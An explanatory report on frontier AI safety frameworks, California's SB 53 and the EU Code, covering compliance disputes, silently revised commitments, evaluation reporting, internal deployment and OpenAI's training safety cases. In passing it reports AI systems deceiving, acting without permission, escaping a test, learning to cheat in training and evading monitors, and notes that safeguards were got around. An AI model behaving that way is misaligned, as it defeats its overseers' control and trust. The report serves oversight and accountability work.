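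None of the laws in Europe or the three states requires developers to get approval before a release, so the companies decide whether to release a model. Anthropic names the two people who make that decision. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group approve its threat models, which describe how a model might cause severe harm and determine where the thresholds lie. Even a firm rule such as OpenAI's depends on someone inside the company judging whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk.

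SB 53 has made the companies' promises to the public more alike, because every large developer must now publish a framework and system cards. Anthropic goes beyond these requirements by also publishing risk reports. In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

In METR's survey, all five companies had procedures for updating their frameworks, but SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing changes covers only the frameworks they publish under the act. Anthropic sets itself a stricter rule for its voluntary policy, which is to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It keeps old versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for most of the recent versions. For the version 3.0 rewrite, it replaced the comparison with a blog post explaining its reasons.

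OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, separating its legal duties from its voluntary policy. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of the older one to the legal requirements.

### One text for two laws

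OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of the fuller safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

METR had already tried to combine the two sets of requirements. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, written as if by an imaginary developer, that any company can copy and complete. The August version mainly followed the EU Code. On 18 November METR published a revision that added California's requirements and a key showing which passages came from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither.

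The Code and California's requirements fit together well as descriptions of how a company manages risk. The template starts with the Code, which requires more detail, and adds California's additional requirements, such as reports on the risks of internal use. Its hypothetical developer always assesses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which covers the main categories in both the EU and California. The developer runs quick tests every time effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, and before it gives a model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. It runs a full assessment before release and, for the most capable models, usually every six months after that.

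A company using METR's template would still have to supply thresholds and safeguards good enough for its own models, which is the hardest part of the work. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, but METR says it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also warns that the text may not comply fully with either set of rules.

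A single document also cannot satisfy both California, which requires a public framework, and the AI Office, which expects an unredacted one. OpenAI's document therefore replaces the European summary but not the full European framework. Incident reports still need separate procedures because the deadlines and authorities differ.

Combining the texts can also increase a company's legal risk. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework has no obvious exception for promises California does not require. If a company included its European commitment to test for manipulation in the shared document and then skipped the tests, it could probably be fined in California as well. Companies therefore have a reason to limit the shared document to what the two laws require and to put more ambitious plans in a policy that neither law enforces.

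## Checks on whether developers kept to what they published, December 2025 to September 2026

A company that keeps its enforceable framework short makes fewer commitments that it could break. To hold a company accountable, outsiders need to know whether it has published a framework, whether the wording is specific enough for the company to violate, and whether the company did what it promised. Between December 2025 and September 2026, two detailed studies examined the wording, which anyone can do because the texts are public. Checking whether companies kept their promises is much harder. In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the two sides disagreed even about what the company had promised.

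### Missing documents

METR's count of twelve frameworks among twenty signatories covers only one kind of document. *Silent Revision* reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers more broadly, found that transparency fell after an initial improvement.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

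Sometimes the disagreement is about whether a product needs new tests. Gallagher describes a case at Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

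A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced new model. This is plausible, but a reasoning mode can also raise a model's score by giving it more time to work, and outsiders cannot see which model a product uses.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. *Silent Revision* reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Anthropic does keep old versions of its voluntary policy online, but a reader trying to establish what the company was legally bound to do in March 2026, for example, would need the earlier versions of the compliance framework.

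### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how much the twelve frameworks commit their companies to. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% if it only acknowledges the criterion, 25% or 50% for partial treatment, 75% or 90% for substantial detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers calculated a weighted average in which four broad areas of risk management count equally.

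The scale rewards precision, for example in the criterion on how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it set intervals in both time and computation. Naver, which tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold, scored 90%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

Overall, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The table compares the median company with the best one in each area, and with a hypothetical company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

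| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance, including transparency | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt the risk committees and internal audits that banks and airlines have used for decades. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where the researchers suspect good methods may not exist yet.

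Most frameworks explain how a company decides whether to release a model, but not how much risk would make it refuse. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, while all twelve scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of a measurable limit, so a company can follow its procedure exactly and still reach almost any decision.

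The transparency scores vary more than most. For promises to share test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%, while the lowest score was 0%. All twelve companies scored 0% for letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, because none had promised to do so. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by allowing the reviewers of its risk reports to publish criticism.

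The scores reflect only whether a company's written framework contains a commitment. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model, while a careful company that writes little would score badly. The choice of what to grade also affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Four researchers scored or reviewed the frameworks and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check individual judgements.

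Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed the company after it rewrote that policy. The institute called the framework comparatively detailed but urged Anthropic to restore its pause commitments and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

### Changes that companies did not announce

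Even a specific promise is of little use if the company can change it without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often this happens. He collected 43 published versions of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with the companies' explanations of their changes, such as changelogs and blog posts, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time.

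For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document, and he also recorded new commitments. A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, unlike a purely stylistic edit.

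Zhu then coded each change by what a reader would learn from the company's explanation alone. If the explanation made clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If it mentioned only the general subject, such as by saying that "procedural commitments" had changed, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. xAI made the other four and explained none of them.

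| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
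| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** |

Zhu calculates two rates of silent changes from these figures. Counting partly announced changes as silent gives a strict rate of 64% (252 of 392). Counting only the changes that the company did not mention at all gives a lenient rate of 30%.

Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 did not mention that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it also removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

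Companies weakened, removed or relocated commitments in 75% of their changes to existing ones. When the 173 new commitments are included, just under half of all material changes went in the weaker direction, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking. It is more troubling that, by the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe what they have added.

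The numbers have several weaknesses. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies under study. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their labels often differed from his on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, but matched his 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore the more reliable of the two. Both rates also depend on how finely the text is divided, and fall to 49% and 20% when Zhu counts whole sections instead of single commitments.

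The legal duties to explain a revision have not visibly helped. The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A general description satisfies both California's duty to justify a change and the EU Code's changelog rule. Zhu proposes requiring developers either to list every material change and its direction or to publish a marked-up copy. He tested a marked-up copy on Anthropic's small revision from 3.0 to 3.1. It showed all five material changes, while a reader of the accompanying notes would have missed or only partly understood two.

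### A numerical limit at xAI

Possible breaches are easier to spot when a commitment is precise. According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models because they act on their own more often.

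The figure of 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50, so the argument moved to which models the limit covered. xAI could also point to its "may utilize" wording as a defense. No law could have settled the matter at the time, since SB 53 was not yet in force.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" classification

The first public allegation of a breach under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can carry out long tasks that involve doing research and using other software. This was the first model OpenAI launched that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

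OpenAI rates a model High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: professional hacking challenges, attacks on flaws in web applications, and a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model met the definition. It did not consider the results proof, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the other two tests were even narrower.

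OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect a model rated High in cybersecurity from theft and to have safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI described both protections and their weaknesses in the system card. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to find a way around the misuse safeguards.

The framework also lists safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, meaning a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not have these safeguards in place. Its complaint therefore depended less on the public release than on OpenAI's internal use of the model, which is harder for outsiders to observe.

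### What the framework required

The disputed words are in a table, in the row for High cybersecurity capability. The risk column describes attackers using the model, and then the model getting around OpenAI's own controls, such as its monitoring. The sentence about the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy.

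OpenAI reads the opening words of that sentence as a condition on the safeguard in the next column, so a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column without that condition, so a High cyber rating is enough to require them.

The framework partly supports OpenAI's position. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could arise in a particular deployment, and if the danger requires autonomy that the model lacks, the safeguard has nothing to prevent. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any of the main risk categories. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry.

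The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is possible. In April 2025, before the dispute, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, summarised the rule as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably".

The two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. So even if the High rating alone triggers the requirement, OpenAI might have met it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. It would have had to show this before using the model widely inside the company.

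The system card suggests that this would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard software, but checked the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would be inadequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, though it had seen signs that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

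### OpenAI's reply and the official response

OpenAI answered the main objection in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous, explained that it had meant to require both capabilities, and promised to make this clearer in future versions. After the allegation, a spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The spokesperson said that the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

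The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if it was unclear.

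The timing also matters legally if the Midas Project's reading is correct, because OpenAI's note would then have changed the framework in substance, and SB 53's 30-day rule for publishing changes would apply. If OpenAI is correct, the note only explained what the text already meant. *Silent Revision*, which includes other companies' frameworks from as late as July 2026, lists no version of the Preparedness Framework after the one in dispute. OpenAI had apparently not published the clearer wording by then, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports that the company had applied its safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model.

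A case for deception would be weak, because OpenAI disclosed the gaps in its tests and monitoring and could invoke SB 53's good-faith exemption. The claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework is stronger. In February OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework, so the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the enforceable one.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation has become public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The suit is based on consumer protection law and public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

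## Running the release and reporting duties inside a company, from January 2026

OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex with a single file of dated evidence, from before the model's wide internal use, showing that it could not act alone for long. Engineers' notes from testing a model may also become legal evidence under SB 53, but the state laws specify little about which notes a company must keep, apart from the text it redacts.

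### One model, from training to publication

The company in the earlier example promised not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until its filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests. Suppose its framework defines such a model as one that scores at least 60%, the average for human specialists, on a 200-question test of laboratory problem-solving. A new model has just finished training.

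Staff begin with a test plan that states which danger each test addresses, which version of the model they will use, and what score would cross the threshold. The plan needs a date and a locked copy, or nobody can later show that the company set the threshold before it saw the score. The usual problem is haste. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules.

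For the capability results, the company has to keep the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the safeguards that were switched on, and every answer with its grade. Some developers report only tests of the finished product with its safeguards active, which makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around them. Others alter a public test without fully explaining how. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a biology test called ProtocolQA with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders need good documentation to understand it.

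The model scores 54%, below the threshold of 60%. Someone now has to write down what the company concludes and who disagreed, because a score alone is rarely conclusive. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating as a precaution. If nobody records the reasoning, an auditor cannot tell whether the company judged the result carefully at the time or made up a justification later.

The company decides to treat its model as dangerous, so the 95% promise applies. To check the published figure, an auditor would need the test requests, the version of the filter that was tested, and proof that the same version was running on release day. Engineers may loosen a filter after the test because it also blocks harmless questions, and the system card then describes a version that is no longer in use.

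Next, a named officer signs and dates a decision that lists the documents he or she has read. Under Google DeepMind's plan, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, responses go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three internal councils given as examples, which leaves unclear who is answerable. The decision may be not to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

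The company then makes any redactions, but the state laws' rules on redaction do not cover evidence that it never put in the document. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that it had not published in full, though it had not asked METR to comment on any specific redaction.

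McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement in the system card. This should be feasible, since several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

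The people who write the system card often work from other people's summaries, which can leave out caveats. Each claim in the card should therefore be traceable to a file.

The last step is certification. Even the three states that do not require it prohibit false claims of compliance. The safest preparation is therefore to list every promise in the framework, with a responsible person and evidence for each. Staff also have to use the version in force at the time, which is easy to get wrong when a framework changes as often as Anthropic's.

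### What makes a test result reportable

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a reporting standard that serves as a checklist for system cards, with advice from 23 experts. Its first version covers tests with set questions on chemical and biological dangers. A company using it reports what each test is for, how the test was built and graded, how the company tried to draw out the model's ability, how the model scored and compared with humans, and how the company interpreted the results. Readers need these details to interpret a score like the hypothetical 54%.

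Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. If the tested version refused 30 of the 200 questions on safety grounds, its 54% score reflects those refusals as well as its knowledge. A version without refusal training might score 63% and cross the threshold. STREAM therefore asks which safeguards were active, what techniques the testers used, and how the score changed under other conditions.

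The test also has too few questions to show that the model is below the specialists. The model answered 108 of 200 correctly, or 54%. If those questions are a random sample of the problems the company cares about, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or seven percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 61%. With 800 questions and the same score, the range would be about 51% to 57%, and the company could say that the model is below the specialists. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so STREAM calls for reporting the number of runs.

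The specialists' 60% needs the same scrutiny. Ten doctoral students with half an hour each are easier for a model to outperform than experienced virologists with a day and a library. Under STREAM, a company should report how it recruited its human participants, how it got their best work, and how their test differed from the model's. A company without a human comparison should explain why and offer another comparison.

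Finally, the report should state what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company recorded this in advance. Otherwise the company could accept the test when the model scores 54% and call the same test unrealistic when the model scores 63%. STREAM also recommends reporting how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

STREAM's criteria cover only the reporting, so a poor test could meet all of them if the company described it fully, though readers could then see that the test was poor. STREAM also leaves out trials with human novices and attacks by expert testers, for which McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary guidance or none.

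Public reporting falls far short of this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published results in a common format and flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single source, and scores that readers should not compare. The tool also breaks down headline scores. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH rests on one subset of the questions.

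They applied the tool to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside body had reported comparable results, the developers had given none of these settings and the outside bodies had given 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results. In about half the groups where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

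Most of these are ordinary performance tests, so the figures do not show how well companies document dangerous capabilities. Companies may also have the missing settings on file. But the disagreement between testers suggests a problem for any framework with a numerical threshold, because the same model could score above or below the threshold depending on the settings.

### Models at work inside the company

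A system card comes too late for a model a company already uses in its own research. Neither the state laws nor the EU Code specifies in detail what a company should report about internal use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk assessments to internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model could get around oversight.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures. Its definition of internal deployment covers any model that does privileged work, such as doing AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. This is wider than the usual meaning, and sensible, because a model that sabotages training code does the same damage whether or not it is also on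 sale.

Their first category is capabilities. A company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computation for running models internally goes to these models. Outsiders could then see how far ahead the internal models are and how quickly the company is automating its research. But competitors could learn of a new model long before its release, or see a rival shift computation towards research and feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad or delayed figures and giving regulators the rest.

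Information about usage shows how far an accident could spread. A fault in a model that generates training data can pass to its successors, and a model that works for days without human direction can do more harm than one that stops every few minutes. Disclosing this information may reveal a company's valuable working methods or attract criticism for weak supervision. Charnock and colleagues concede that a vaguer public summary cannot stop a regulator from being alarmed by the full version.

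Disclosing safety mitigations lets outside experts find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Details of the mitigations could also help a thief or a misaligned model evade the monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are mostly safe to describe, from the design of particular monitors.

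Governance disclosures cover prohibited uses, staff access, and what the company does when a model misbehaves. They show whether the company has thought about dangers such as a model altering its own weights, and whether a few people control a very powerful system. But a company that expects to publish whatever it finds may look less closely. A company may also cite a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

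The table sorts their main examples by how sensitive they consider them.

| Category | Public document | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad differences from public models; test scores; model family after a short delay | Model family before release; detailed use of computation |
| Usage | General kinds of work, such as coding or producing data | Specific training pipelines; degree of autonomy |
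| Safety mitigations | Training methods; general account of safeguards | Monitor designs; detailed results of attacks on safeguards; protection against theft |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; how staff can raise concerns; how often rules change | Which employees have access; details of audits |

If a company will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the broad differences in capability, the safeguards, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The last item may be the most useful, because a falling share would show human oversight shrinking from one report to the next. The figure could also expose gaps in that oversight, so they suggest it may belong in the private report.

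They prefer a separate report to a chapter in the system card, because research use continues between releases. A company would update the report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. If the system's risks are much the same, the new report could largely confirm the previous one.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could struggle to verify such a report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because the written record could later be used against them. This is optimistic about the confidential summary, because outsiders never see it and a state office that cannot inspect the model has little to compare it with. A stronger check is the kind of access METR had for its *Frontier Risk Report*, when four companies let it examine their most capable internal models.

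### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

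METR reviewed this section and saw considerably more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up. From an earlier review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a report on sabotage, and answers to more than two dozen questions about that report. In that earlier review, published as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence "generally clearly represented".

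This time METR found a mistake in the presentation. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", and after contacting them Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR found this only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up that were not in the public report.

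METR's larger objections concerned the reasoning:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Every participant could have put the chance at 45% and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.
- METR's own experiments on software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences without arguing why it would come first.
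- Models could greatly speed up AI progress without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction.

METR considered the survey's small sample and wording minor problems. In the title and introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

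METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report: its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A model used only inside a company would have no record of public use, so the company's own evidence would have to be much better.

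METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May, when the model was already in wide use. The review could therefore improve the next report, but it came too late to affect the release decision. METR published one review of the original text and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result. Anthropic removed nothing from either, though it had the right to veto publication. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

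Such reviews are also not automatic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Moving the decision before training

A system card or risk report cannot prevent harm a model does during training or testing. In August 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, so it can also learn to cheat.

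On 28 September OpenAI made this a general position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed them for AI development, including training.

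The new position covers every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's rating, unlike the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models. The case has to explain how the company discourages misbehaviour in training, contains the model, and monitors it.

The procedure includes more internal opposition than a normal release does. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company also needs a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

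OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can test known parts against known loads, but a model may develop new abilities during the training run that the safety case is meant to justify. Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it.

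The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under a board committee's oversight.

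The public would see little of this evidence. As 卜 describes the guidelines, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case and auditors get enough access to verify it, while the public receives the findings of investigations into serious incidents. California probably could not fine OpenAI for starting a run without a safety case unless the company put the requirement in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Competitors have no such duty. On 30 November OpenAI asked for industry-wide limits requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One of its reasons was that pausing alone had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

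## Turning commitments into runtime controls and logs: methods published in 2026

OpenAI's safety cases concern a model before and during training. Once the model works as an agent, choosing its own steps and tools to pursue a goal, it may take thousands of actions on one task, and people read few of them. A developer that promises in its safety framework to keep its agents under control therefore needs runtime controls, which allow, block, delay or escalate an action while the agent is running, and execution logs, which let someone reconstruct afterwards what the agent did. Several papers published in 2026 propose ways to turn such promises into controls and logs, though most of them describe designs without testing them.

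### What Anthropic means by a transparent agent

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, published in August 2025, has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with what people want, protect privacy, and secure the agent's interactions with other systems.

Anthropic uses "transparency" to mean that people can see how an agent is approaching a problem. Its example is an agent asked to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. If the agent starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts, its user may be baffled. A transparent agent would explain that churn is 40% higher among customers whose sales representatives sit in a noisy open office, so it is asking for a noise assessment and proposing new desks. The user can then check the figure or redirect the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming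 agent, shows users a to-do list that changes as it works. Anthropic admits that the right level of detail is hard to find, because people can't judge the agent's progress from too little and are overwhelmed by too much.

This kind of transparency helps one user follow one task, whereas system cards inform the public about a model. The explanation also comes from the agent itself, so an auditor reviewing the task three months later needs a record that does not depend on the agent's account.

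Anthropic's follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), describes how the company applied the principles. Users can set each kind of action to be always allowed, allowed only with approval, or blocked. People start to ignore approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions, so Claude Code can instead present its whole plan for approval before it begins. Work that an agent hands to other agents is harder to follow, and Anthropic is still looking for a good way to show it.

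Claude stops to check with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic presents this as a success of its training. It also means that human oversight of difficult work depends heavily on whether the model stops to check. Neither document specifies which records a company should keep of the times when the model did not.

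### From a promise to a control

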